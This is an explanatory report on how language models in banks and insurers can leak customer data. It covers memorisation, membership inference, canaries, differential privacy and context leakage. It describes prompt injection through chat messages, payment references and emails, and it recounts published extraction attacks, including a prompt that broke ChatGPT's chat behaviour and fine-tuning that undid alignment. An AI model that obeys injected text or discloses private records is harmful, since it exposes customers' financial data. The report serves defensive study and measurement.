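# Prompt-based data leakage from language models in finance, and the privacy risks for customers

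## How language models in finance come to hold customer data

Prompt-based data leakage happens when a language model discloses private information in response to a prompt. In finance, this is mostly customer information, such as names, account numbers, balances, card payments, loan applications and complaints. Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms connect language models to these records so that the models can answer questions, summarise files and carry out small tasks. With this access, a model can sometimes reveal a record to someone who should not see it.

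A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. From the tokens it has received so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete. Each step computes

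P(next token | context, weights).

A language model computes its answer from only its weights and its context, with some randomness in picking each token. The weights are the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is everything the model receives as input when it answers. If an answer contains a customer's real account number, the number came from the weights or the context, barring a lucky guess. Models also make up numbers that look right, which is an error but not a leak. Disclosing private text held in the weights is called training-data leakage, and disclosing private text from the context is called context leakage.

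### Customer data in the weights

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They pre-train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, then fine-tune it on a smaller and often private set to improve it at a particular job. An insurer might fine-tune a model on old claims letters, or a bank on transcripts of calls to its service line. *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025), guidance from FS-ISAC, the financial sector's body for sharing security information, gives recordings of customer service calls as an example of the unstructured material that generative AI draws on. Training adjusts the model's weights to make text like the training text more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns this way, but sometimes it also stores a particular passage that it can reproduce, which researchers call memorisation.

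Few financial firms pre-train their own language models. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 63% of the financial firms surveyed used internal workflows built on an outside company's model. A bank's private records are therefore more likely to enter a model's weights through fine-tuning than through pre-training. It is less clear how many firms fine-tune on customer data. The Cambridge researchers sorted 227 firms by the origin of their AI, and 155 had in-house or fine-tuned models while 72 had off-the-shelf or vendor-built ones. However, the larger group combines fine-tuned language models with other kinds of in-house systems, and the count does not show what data went into them.

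Fine-tuning is also the riskier stage. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, explains that pre-training typically uses each piece of text only once, among a vast variety of others, whereas fine-tuning often runs several times over a much smaller set, so each record has a stronger effect on the model. The survey illustrates the difference with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Under rigorous test conditions, existing methods did no better than guessing against pre-training data, but were "markedly more effective" against fine-tuned models. Newer methods that pool weak signals across a whole document, or that train hundreds of comparison models, have begun to work against pre-training data too.

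Once a model has been trained on a record, a bank has little control over who can reach that record. Everyone who uses the model uses the same weights, which cannot be set to show a passage to a mortgage adviser but hide it from a customer. FS-ISAC therefore advises firms not to use sensitive data to tune a model meant for people who lack access to that data. If a customer asks a firm to forget their data, the firm must also be able to trace where it used the data, which is difficult with free text unless someone has tagged it with the customer's name. Even if the firm can trace the data, an administrator cannot erase it from the weights the way they would delete a row from a database.

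### Customer data in the context

The context of a bank's assistant begins with a system prompt, in which the firm sets out the assistant's role and limits. Users normally cannot see this prompt. The rest of the context is the conversation so far and material that software fetches during the conversation.

Customer data can enter a language model's context through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document store and adds what it finds to the context. Software usually converts each passage in the store into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's question, and copies the passages closest in meaning to the question into the context. The store may hold public product terms, but it may also hold letters, case notes or contracts that name customers.

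Language models can also fetch data through tools. An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to look up an account or send a payment. The model generates a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. An agent may repeat this many times before it replies, gathering more data each time.

Data in the context can pose a greater privacy risk than data in the weights because they are current and exact. The model can give this morning's balance to the penny without having memorised anything. But the data are also easier to control, because a firm can decide before each answer what goes in. FS-ISAC distinguishes coarse controls, which check whether a user may draw on a collection of documents at all, from fine controls, which check each item of data or filter the output before the user sees it. The risks discussed below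 depend heavily on whether a firm has built those checks, and whether it has put them in software or only written them into the system prompt.

### One routine question

Suppose a customer types "show me my recent transactions" into a banking app. Designs differ between banks, but a typical assistant would handle the request roughly like this.

| Step | What reaches the model | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
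| The customer logs in | Nothing yet; the app notes whose session this is | Nobody |
| The app prepares the context | System prompt, list of tools, perhaps the customer's name and customer number | The bank or its supplier |
| The customer sends the question | The question and any earlier messages | Whoever is holding the phone |
| The model generates a request to the transaction tool | The request itself, which stays in the context | The model |
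| The bank's software returns the records | Dates, amounts, balances, merchant names, payment references, details of other parties | The bank's systems, merchants, and people who have paid the customer |
| A search adds a help page about pending payments | The text of the page | Bank staff |
| The model generates the answer | Everything above | All of these people and systems |

Whether a chat can expose another customer's transactions depends largely on how the customer number gets into the request to the transaction tool. If the bank's software takes the number from the login session, nothing typed in the chat can retrieve another customer's transactions. But if the model fills in the number, any text that influences the model can influence whose records the tool returns.

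The tool may also return more data than the answer needs. When a customer asks for their last five purchases, it might return ninety days of payments, with running balances and the other parties' account details. The extra data stays in the context, and the model could reveal it when answering a later question. The customer could have looked up most of it, but a carelessly built tool might also return an internal fraud flag or a note about someone who shares the account.

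Anyone who sends the customer even a small sum can usually attach a short payment reference, and that text enters the model's context alongside the bank's own instructions.

### Whose text reaches the model

Banks build assistants for genuine customers, and most of the time the assistant shows them their own data, as intended. A leak occurs if the answer contains somebody else's data. This can happen because the customer went looking for it or, without any attack, because a tool returned the wrong file.

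An impostor who has stolen a customer's password or picked up their unlocked phone can use the bank's assistant as if they were the customer. The model receives the same sort of text from both people and cannot reliably tell them apart. If the impostor sees the customer's transactions, the failure lies in the login, and the ordinary transactions page would have shown them too. The assistant does make the theft quicker, since it can summarise years of financial records in answer to one question. It becomes the cause of the leak where the bank relies on the model itself to check identity, because an impostor can then try to persuade it to accept them as the customer.

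An outsider's text reaches the model through material it reads, not through the chat. This material could be a payment reference, an email, an uploaded invoice or a web page. *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, describes an agent that reads an email, extracts data from it, queries internal databases and produces a full response with no human involved. The sender of that email has supplied text to a system with access to the firm's records.

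Some firms also provide assistants for their employees. PYMNTS's *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the bank added generative features to EricaAssist, an agent that works alongside its customer service staff. Service staff generally need to look up many customers in a day, so their tool may have far wider access than one that serves a single account holder. An employee can misuse it out of curiosity or for money. An honest employee can also cause harm by asking it to summarize a document that an outsider has tampered with.

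A customer-facing tool can draw on a very large amount of data even when each answer is short. *Visa debuts AI-based financial advice* (Adams, 2026) describes an assistant for banking apps that uses information from 257 billion card transactions a year. That figure describes the data used by the whole service, and it does not mean that any one conversation can reach individual payments from across the network.

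### Prompt injection

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to answer. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the firm or user it serves. In direct injection, the attacker, who may be an impostor or a dishonest customer, enters the text in the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker hides it in data that the model reads, such as a payment reference or an email.

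The weakness arises because the system prompt, question and transaction records all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts and train models to give the firm's instructions priority, but this priority is a learned tendency that other text can sometimes override. FINRA states that a generative system cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from hidden malicious ones. It also explains that firms' existing defences can miss prompt injection because they are designed to keep intruders out, and prompt injection misuses access the system already has.

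Injection can cause leakage, but an injected instruction may instead aim at a payment or a false answer and disclose nothing. Leakage can also happen without injection. A plain question can bring out private data if the context contains too much, and researchers have obtained memorised text from models without overriding any instruction. Extraction is the wider term for deliberately obtaining private data from a model through its answers, however the request is worded. An outsider who relies on indirect injection also needs a way to retrieve the data, such as a tool that can send messages, because the answer appears on someone else's screen. An assistant that can only read and reply therefore gives such an attacker fewer ways to retrieve it.

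### Two neighbouring problems

People often use "AI data leak" to describe events in which no model revealed anything. The most common is an employee pasting customer details into an outside chatbot. Sending the message discloses the data outside the firm, whatever the chatbot replies. FS-ISAC tells firms to teach staff that putting classified information into a mass consumer model is unacceptable. Customers also upload their own data. Research published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that 16% of consumers use AI to support their personal finances, and that one in five of those users have uploaded personal financial documents. A chatbot could later reveal such data in response to a prompt if its provider trains on them or it retrieves them for the wrong person, but that leak would be separate from the original disclosure and have a different cause.

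Ordinary breaches can also be confused with prompt-based leakage. Assistants produce logs of what people asked and what the model answered, and a thief can copy those logs without writing a prompt. FS-ISAC lists the familiar remedies of encryption, access controls and monitoring. Du and colleagues also describe side channels, in which an eavesdropper infers private content from indirect signals from a system. Neither log theft nor a side-channel attack counts as prompt-based leakage. But if an attacker's text induces an agent to open a stored file and repeat its contents, the disclosure does count, because the data came out through the model in response to text in its context.

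### How widely financial firms use such systems

The most recent official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, and 56% of the systems they reported were generative AI. Of the 105 firms that answered every question, 80% had deployed agents. Only 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, although firms' plans for the coming year would raise that to 34%. Agents with broad autonomy were in use at 2% of firms, and at most 9% had or planned agents for sensitive actions such as initiating payments.

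Evidence from the United States is similar. FINRA reported in December 2025 that its member firms used generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them, with a focus on internal processes. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025), a law firm's digest of the findings, also lists conversational question answering among the common uses. For now, then, the typical user of a language model in a financial firm is probably an employee rather than a member of the public using a chatbot.

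The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found more customer-facing activity. In its survey of 352 financial firms worldwide, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, 71% were piloting or using generative AI, 52% agents, and 74% AI for customer support. The gap between this last figure and the British 16% is smaller than it looks, because the 74% includes pilots, which outnumber full deployments, and covers any type of AI support, while the British question covered agents that communicate automatically.

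These surveys probably all overstate adoption across the sector. The Cambridge researchers warn that participation was voluntary and that firms already engaged with AI were more likely to respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a broader survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with about 75% in the regulators' 2024 survey. Firm size may explain part of the gap, since larger firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Larger firms also tend to have more customers, so the number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how many people's data models can access.

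Controls have lagged behind use. DIGIT reports that 94% of the British firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported leakage testing. The leakage testing figure is hard to interpret because "leakage" in machine learning can also mean that test data have slipped into the training set, which is a problem of accuracy rather than customer privacy.

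## How leakage is defined and measured

A bank can test its language model for leakage in several different ways. Its staff might ask the assistant for other customers' account numbers and count the refusals, check whether the model gives an unusually high probability to a particular customer's letter, or plant a fake secret in the training data and look for it afterwards. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a leakage figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

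### Memorisation and extraction

Researchers usually define memorisation by what a model outputs, because they can't simply look up a customer's record in its weights. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls text extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. Extractable text is "k-eidetic memorised" if it appears in at most k training documents, and a low k is generally more worrying. For example, a model that reproduces a bank's own postal address reveals nothing private, since that address is on every letter the bank sends, but a customer's address might appear in only one letter, so reproducing it could expose private information.

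Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, separated two definitions that much later work uses:

- Text is **extractably memorised** if an attacker who cannot see the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output that text exactly.
- Text is **discoverably memorised** if the model outputs it when given the words that came before it in the training data.

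Discoverable memorisation is easier to measure, because a tester with the training data can split each document in two, prompt the model with the first part and compare the output with the rest. Most outsiders could not do this, but someone with half of a customer's letter could enter it to try to obtain the rest.

Under both definitions, almost any text would count as memorised if the tester could include it in the prompt, because models are good at repeating text on request. A capable model can also sometimes complete a passage correctly just because the passage is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, address both problems by running the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have memorised. They tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages and looked for exact matches over the next 10 tokens. The model matched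 7.54% of passages from its training data, but they estimated a false-positive rate of 1.84%, using entries from after the training data ended. Good guessing would therefore produce roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. Over 50 tokens, the false-positive rate fell almost to zero.

A 50-token measure is awkward for finance, where the most sensitive items are often much shorter. Random digits are harder to guess than encyclopaedia prose, so the Wikipedia rate does not apply to account numbers. A bank would need its own comparison group, such as customers who joined after it collected the training data.

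### Extraction, reconstruction and inference of personal data

An attacker who already knows something about a customer has an easier task than one who knows nothing. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) defines three attacks on personal data, based on what the attacker already knows.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Example from a model fine-tuned on complaints |
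|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No knowledge of particular training records | Collect any customers' names and account numbers |
| Reconstruction | A training sentence with the personal detail removed | Work out whose name the bank blacked out of a published complaint |
| Inference | The same sentence and a list of candidates that includes the answer | Pick the complainant from ten known customers |

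Lukas and colleagues score extraction by recall, the share of the personal details in the training data that the attacker obtained, and by precision, the share of the details obtained that came from the training data. An attacker can raise recall by generating more text, but precision may fall as the model invents more details. They score reconstruction and inference by the share of correct guesses. Picking one complainant from ten at random succeeds 10% of the time, so a success rate of 15% would be weak evidence of a leak and 90% would be very strong evidence.

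They also leave out details that the model could produce before fine-tuning, because a model may well complete the name of a famous chief executive without having seen the bank's files. This rule can undercount leaks, for instance when a customer shares a name with a celebrity.

### Checking output against real records

Language models readily produce text that looks like personal data, and most of it can be fictitious. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) sent 5,000 prompts per run to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. On average, a run produced 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 matched addresses in the Enron emails. Of 939 apparent phone numbers, 15 matched. The true number of leaks could be higher, because the researchers checked only against the Enron emails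 and the model had other training data, but counting every string in the right format would still have given a total many times too large.

A model can produce a real account number by chance, so a match does not always prove leakage. Suppose a bank has ten million accounts and gives each an eight-digit number. There are 100 million such numbers, so a model that invents one at random will match a real account one time in ten. The tester also needs to check whether the number belongs to the name beside it, and whether that record was in the training data or the context. Outsiders usually cannot check this, which is one reason to be careful with screenshots that appear to show a chatbot revealing someone's account details.

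### Why one refusal proves little

Suppose a tester asks a bank's assistant for another customer's balance, and it refuses. Because the software picks tokens with some randomness, the same prompt may get a different answer next time. If each attempt leaks with probability p, then n independent attempts all stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each prompt has a 0.1% chance of leaking data, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 3,000 attempts it is about 95%. A script could send that many prompts quickly unless the bank limits how often each user can ask.

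A model that leaks on 0.3% of attempts has about a one in twenty chance of completing a 1,000-attempt test without a leak, so a tester who sees none cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, if customers sent the same kind of prompt 100,000 times a month, the model would leak about 300 times a month.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) tested the formula by generating 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed rates matched its predictions. They also show how a single attempt can miss a leak. Researchers often test a model by always taking its most likely next token, which gives the same answer every time. In one example, this method failed to reproduce a memorised passage because a single token in it was the model's second choice. With random sampling, the model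 produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts. Needing about six attempts is a small obstacle for an attacker who can check the results elsewhere, as with a card number.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to leak, so an attacker who rewords the prompt after each refusal may succeed sooner than it predicts. If the bank's software never puts other customers' records in the context, p is zero for those records and repeated attempts will not leak them.

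Some probabilities are also too small to matter in practice. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some book passages, judging by the comparison with unseen text, but would output them with a probability of only about 10⁻²¹. An attacker would need around 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of getting such a passage. The researchers therefore call text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison and an attacker could almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of queries. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by the comparison alone, but only 12.3% was extractable with a limit of 100,000 queries.

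### Membership inference

Membership inference gives an attacker less than extraction does, because it reveals only whether a record was in the training data, but that fact can still be sensitive. If a lender fine-tuned a model only on letters from customers in arrears, an attacker who learned that a customer's letter was in the training data would know that the customer had fallen behind on payments.

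*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A tester trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a new record of the same kind. The attacker receives the record, queries the model and guesses whether the record was in the training data. A simple strategy is to guess yes whenever the model gives the record a high probability. A stronger one is to train many comparison models, some with the record and some without, and see which group the tester's model more closely resembles.

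Average accuracy is a poor measure of attacks that try to identify which records a model was trained on. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to anyone. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of training records the attack correctly flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%.

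An attack's precision, the share of flagged records that were actually in the training data, also depends on how common training records are among the candidates. Suppose an attack flags 10% of training records and wrongly flags 1% of others. If it is tried on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data, it will flag 10 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so about nine in ten of the people flagged will not have been in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that a leading attack's precision on well-trained models fell substantially from near-perfect when the tests used realistic proportions of training records.

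A careless choice of records can also make an attack look better than it is. If all the training letters date from 2024 and all the others from 2026, a program could sort them by date without using the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods of this sort have beaten published attacks on the same benchmarks. A bank that fine-tunes its own model can avoid the problem by holding back a random sample of letters for comparison. A customer who suspects that a bank trained on their letter is in a weaker position, because they cannot train a second model without the letter.

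### Planted secrets

A developer can also plant artificial secrets, known as canaries, in the training data and measure how well the model retains them. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this method and used it on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The developer might add a sentence that gives a fictitious customer a random six-digit code. After training, they calculate the probability that the model assigns to that sentence with each of the million possible codes, and rank them. The measure of memorisation is

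exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code).

If the true code ranks first, its exposure is about 20, the maximum for a million possible codes. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10, so an attacker who tried the codes in the model's order would need 1,000 guesses instead of up to a million. A code halfway down the list, about where chance would put it on average, has an exposure of 1.

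Exposure can detect memorisation too weak to appear in the model's answers, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out. It also avoids the problem of predictable text, because only the planted sentence could make the model favour one random code over another. However, a developer must plant canaries before training, so a bank that buys a finished model cannot use them to test the supplier's training. A canary also represents real records only if it resembles them, so a code planted once may understate the risk to a customer whose account number appears in thirty letters.

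### Differential privacy

All the tests above measure how well particular attacks work, and someone may later invent a better one. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit that holds for every attack on the trained model. A developer typically achieves it by capping how much each record can influence each training step and adding random noise.

Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, and let M be the training process. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

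P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one customer's record can make any given outcome at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. The probability may exceed that limit by up to a small amount, δ (delta), which developers often set near one divided by the number of records. In "pure" differential privacy, δ = 0.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular record was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. Under pure differential privacy, what the attacker learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

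| | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest multiplier, e^ε | 7.39 | 2,981 |
| Highest possible odds | 0.075 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| Highest possible probability | about 7% | about 97% |

At ε = 2, the attacker remains fairly sure that the record was not in the training data, whatever attack they use. At ε = 8, they could become nearly certain that it was. These are upper limits on what an attacker could learn, and real attacks may reveal far less. Lukas and colleagues trained models at ε = 8, a value similar to some that Apple and Google have used, and those models leaked much less than unprotected ones. But that protection is an experimental finding, and the mathematical guarantee at ε = 8 is very weak.

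The guarantee also weakens when one customer appears in many records. Suppose a bank trains at ε = 2 per record and a customer appears in four call transcripts. Removing one transcript can change the odds by a factor of up to e², so removing all four can change them by up to e⁸. The customer is therefore protected only at ε = 8, and the attacker's ceiling rises from 7% to 97%. The bank could instead treat all of a customer's records as a single unit, but it would have to link them before training and add more noise, which tends to make the model less useful.

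Differential privacy may not be enough to protect a customer, because the customer's details also appear in other people's records. Lukas and colleagues distinguish between the person who contributed a text and the person it is about. A customer's account number might appear in a spouse's complaint, a landlord's email and an adviser's notes. Differential privacy can hide whether any one of these people contributed to the training data, but the model can still learn the number they all mention.

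Differential privacy in training does not protect data in the context, because it limits only what the weights retain. A model trained with a very small ε can still copy a customer's balance from the context into an answer.

### Measuring leaks from the context

Testing for context leakage is simpler in one respect, because the tester can know exactly what the context contains. The tester can put a fictitious customer's file in the context, try to extract it, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal. However, if the test counts only answers that contain the secret, it will miss answers that reveal it indirectly.

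Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, define an inference game that covers both kinds of leak. In a bank, it might go like this:

1. A tester puts a randomly chosen customer file in the model's context. Some files record a missed loan payment and others do not.
2. The attacker sends a fixed number of prompts and reads the answers.
3. The attacker guesses whether the file records a missed payment.

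The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If the attacker says "missed payment" for 70% of the files that record one and 20% of those that do not, the advantage is 0.5. Perfect guessing scores 1. Flipping a coin scores 0, and so does saying "missed payment" every time, since both rates are then 100%. For a secret number, the attacker's success rate is compared with the chance of a lucky guess, which is one in 10,000 for a random four-digit code.

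The attacker can prepare by running the same model on invented files, some with a missed payment and some without, and training a second model to spot differences in the answers. Fairoze and colleagues recovered secrets this way from answers that looked harmless. Their attacker has to know which model the target uses and roughly what its context looks like. To recover a number, the attacker must also know its length, which is easy to find for account numbers in a standard format.

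### What each measure can show

These measures are not interchangeable. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run a strong membership inference attack. They found no correlation between the attack's success on a passage and how easily they could extract that passage. So even if a bank's model resists membership inference, the bank cannot assume that the model will not reproduce a customer's letter.

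| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Verified extraction | An attacker using this method could obtain these real records | That the other records are safe |
| Attack success rate | How often the tested prompts led to disclosure | How well other prompts would work, or how often anyone will try them |
| Membership inference | The model behaves differently on its training records than on similar new ones | That anyone could obtain the contents of a record |
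| Canary exposure | How strongly a training process retains rare text | Which real customers' records the model memorised |
| Differential privacy | A limit on what any attack can reveal about one record's presence in the training data | Protection for facts repeated across records, or for anything in the context |
| Advantage in the inference game | The answers carry information about the context, even if they never state it | The most that a better attacker could learn |

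## Experiments on extracting training data

Researchers have extracted training data from open models and commercial chatbots, but most of the text they recovered was already on the public web. Only a few have fine-tuned a model on records like those a bank holds and then tried to extract them. Their results are more mixed than headlines about ChatGPT suggest.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2 short snippets of web text and collected its output. They checked the output by hand using Google searches and confirmed about 600 memorised passages, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses. These passages made up roughly 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, according to Nasr and colleagues.

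The total was small mainly because checking by hand is slow. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the 2023 paper, used a similar method on nine open models but automatically searched nine terabytes of web text for matches. GPT-2 alone produced 165,628 different memorised passages of 50 tokens, so the older method had worked far better than manual checking could show.

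Commercial chatbots at first seemed much safer. Their developers put them through alignment, further training that teaches a model to act as a helpful assistant and refuse some requests. When Nasr and colleagues sent snippets of web text to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the tokens it generated belonged to a memorised passage. The figure was 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the chat alignment.

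Researchers found a type of prompt that made gpt-3.5-turbo abandon its chat behaviour and produce text resembling raw web pages. They recovered 27,171 different memorised passages for about $200. An automated detector found phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of the outputs where the model had abandoned its chat behaviour. The detector recognised only their format, so the model may have invented some of them.

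The researchers found this flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI blocked the attack, but models can still lose their chat behaviour in other ways. The same approach worked poorly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, where prompts costing $113 produced text from 23 training documents.

A second attack used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of a model on examples they supply. Nasr and colleagues trained copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue a text instead of chatting. Before this training, fewer than 1% of outputs contained memorised text. Afterwards, the figure was 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and 20.5% for GPT-4. The recovered passages were not among the examples supplied, so the models must already have memorised them, and alignment had only stopped the models from outputting them. Contact details appeared in only three of the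 1,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 and two of those from GPT-4. The researchers thought this attack would be harder to block without significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

At least one later model has been more resistant to extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to make commercial models reproduce copyrighted books. GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts than other models, 20 times as many in one comparison, and refused to continue after reproducing about 4% of the text. The researchers concluded that extraction remained a risk despite the safeguards. However, famous books appear many times on the web, so these results are a poor guide to how easily someone could extract a letter that appeared only once in a model's training data.

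### Real details and invented ones

Makhlouf and colleagues looked for personal details, using the Enron emails as their reference. The run described earlier, which found 27 real addresses among 1,632 plausible ones, was part of their study of seven open models. An earlier experiment by other researchers used the same model and number of prompts and reported 245 email addresses, but did not check them against the training data.

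Across 315,000 outputs, the seven models revealed 2,934 different real email addresses and phone numbers. Larger models revealed more. In one family of models that differed only in size, the number of real addresses per 5,000 prompts rose from 6 for a model with 160 million weights to 263 for one with 1.4 billion. Larger models' address-like strings were also more likely to be real, with 7.5% real for the largest model, which had six billion weights, compared with 0.3% for the smallest. A bank that tests a small model and then deploys a larger one could therefore underestimate the risk.

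The attacker needed little prior knowledge to extract addresses. Prompts that imitated only the layout of an email recovered 374 real addresses per run from the largest model, compared with 413 for prompts that used the opening words of real training emails. Prior knowledge helped more with phone numbers, where the layout prompts recovered 76 and the prompts with real openings recovered 180. Banks also use standard layouts when they write to customers, so an outsider could learn much of a layout from letters the bank has sent them.

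### Fine-tuning on financial documents

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran the experiment closest to a bank's situation. They took roughly 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The model had to sort each document into one of 52 types, such as a loan application or an insurance policy. The documents contained fictitious names, addresses, card numbers and account numbers, but the correct answers contained only the document type. A firm might easily assume that a model trained for this task would not retain personal data.

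To test that assumption, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens that came before a personal detail and checked whether its most likely continuation was that detail. They ran the same test on the model before fine-tuning.

| Personal detail | Correct completions before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| Companies | 3,092 | 2,892 |
| Email addresses | 2,176 | 2,695 |
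| Postal addresses | 577 | 990 |
| Other | 342 | 295 |
| **All** | **9,589** | **10,473** |

Fine-tuning raised the total by only 9%, so most of the apparent leakage cannot have come from it. A model can guess stock values such as "John Doe", which the dataset sometimes repeats, and can often predict an email address from the name before it. The increase of 884 is probably a better guide to the harm than the full 10,473, but it is a net figure. Fine-tuning may have exposed more than 884 details while making the model worse at guessing others.

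Szep and colleagues describe fine-tuning as increasing leakage of every type of detail in this dataset, but their counts of leaked details fell for companies and for the "other" category, which matters most to a bank because it includes card and account numbers. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that fine-tuning can expose postal and email addresses, but little evidence that it exposes card or account numbers.

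Leakage also varied by language. English and Spanish documents leaked the most and German, Italian and Swedish ones the least, with Dutch and French in between. The largest gap, between Spanish and Swedish, was 3.8 percentage points. The differences were too consistent across three training runs to be due to chance. But these rates include details that the model could have guessed without fine-tuning, so Spanish names may have been easier to guess.

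The same researchers also used real medical records, including 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The basic test recovered only one name from these summaries, both before and after fine-tuning. When the researchers also gave the model the first letter of each name, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to an average of 46 over five training runs, but the number of different names stayed at around 15. The real names were evidently much harder to extract than the synthetic ones, which is somewhat reassuring for a bank whose files resemble the hospital's.

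### Protections tested on the same documents

Szep and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce leakage from the financial documents. Besides differential privacy, they tested unlearning, which is further training that makes the model less likely to produce chosen details. They also used preference training, in which they trained the model on pairs of texts, one with personal details and one with those details masked, to favour the masked version.

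| Training | Documents sorted correctly | Names completed | All details completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 3,402 | 9,589 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87% | 3,601 | 10,473 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 75% | 3,563 | 10,001 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 66% | 3,304 | 9,448 |
| Unlearning | 76% | 2,717 or 4,031 | 9,889 |
| Preference training | 79% | 2,616 | 7,666 |

With differential privacy at ε = 2, the model completed slightly fewer details than it had before fine-tuning, but it also sorted a third of the documents wrongly, which a bank would be unlikely to accept. At ε = 6, about half of the increase from fine-tuning remained. Differential privacy could not be expected to reduce completions much below the starting level, since it limits what the model learns from the new records but not what it could already guess.

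Preference training did go lower, to 20% below the starting level. It seems to have taught the model to withhold personal details in general, including ones it would have guessed. That helps with ordinary prompts, but it may only hide what the weights contain. Nasr and colleagues' fine-tuning attack worked by undoing similar alignment, and Szep and colleagues did not test whether someone could undo theirs.

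The unlearning result is unclear because the paper gives two different counts for names. Unlearning was almost as effective as preference training if the lower count is right, but worse than no protection if the higher one is. The higher count agrees with the paper's total for all details. In either case, the researchers unlearned one group of names and tested the model on others, so the experiment does not show whether a bank could make a model forget a particular customer at that customer's request.

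The ranking was different for the hospital records. With the one-billion-weight model, differential privacy reduced the average number of matching names from 1,562 to 327, while preference training reduced it only to 1,343. With a model eight times larger, preference training reduced the average from 5,469 to 18, while differential privacy reduced it to 1,177. A bank could not safely choose a protection based on one of these tests and apply it to a different model or set of documents.

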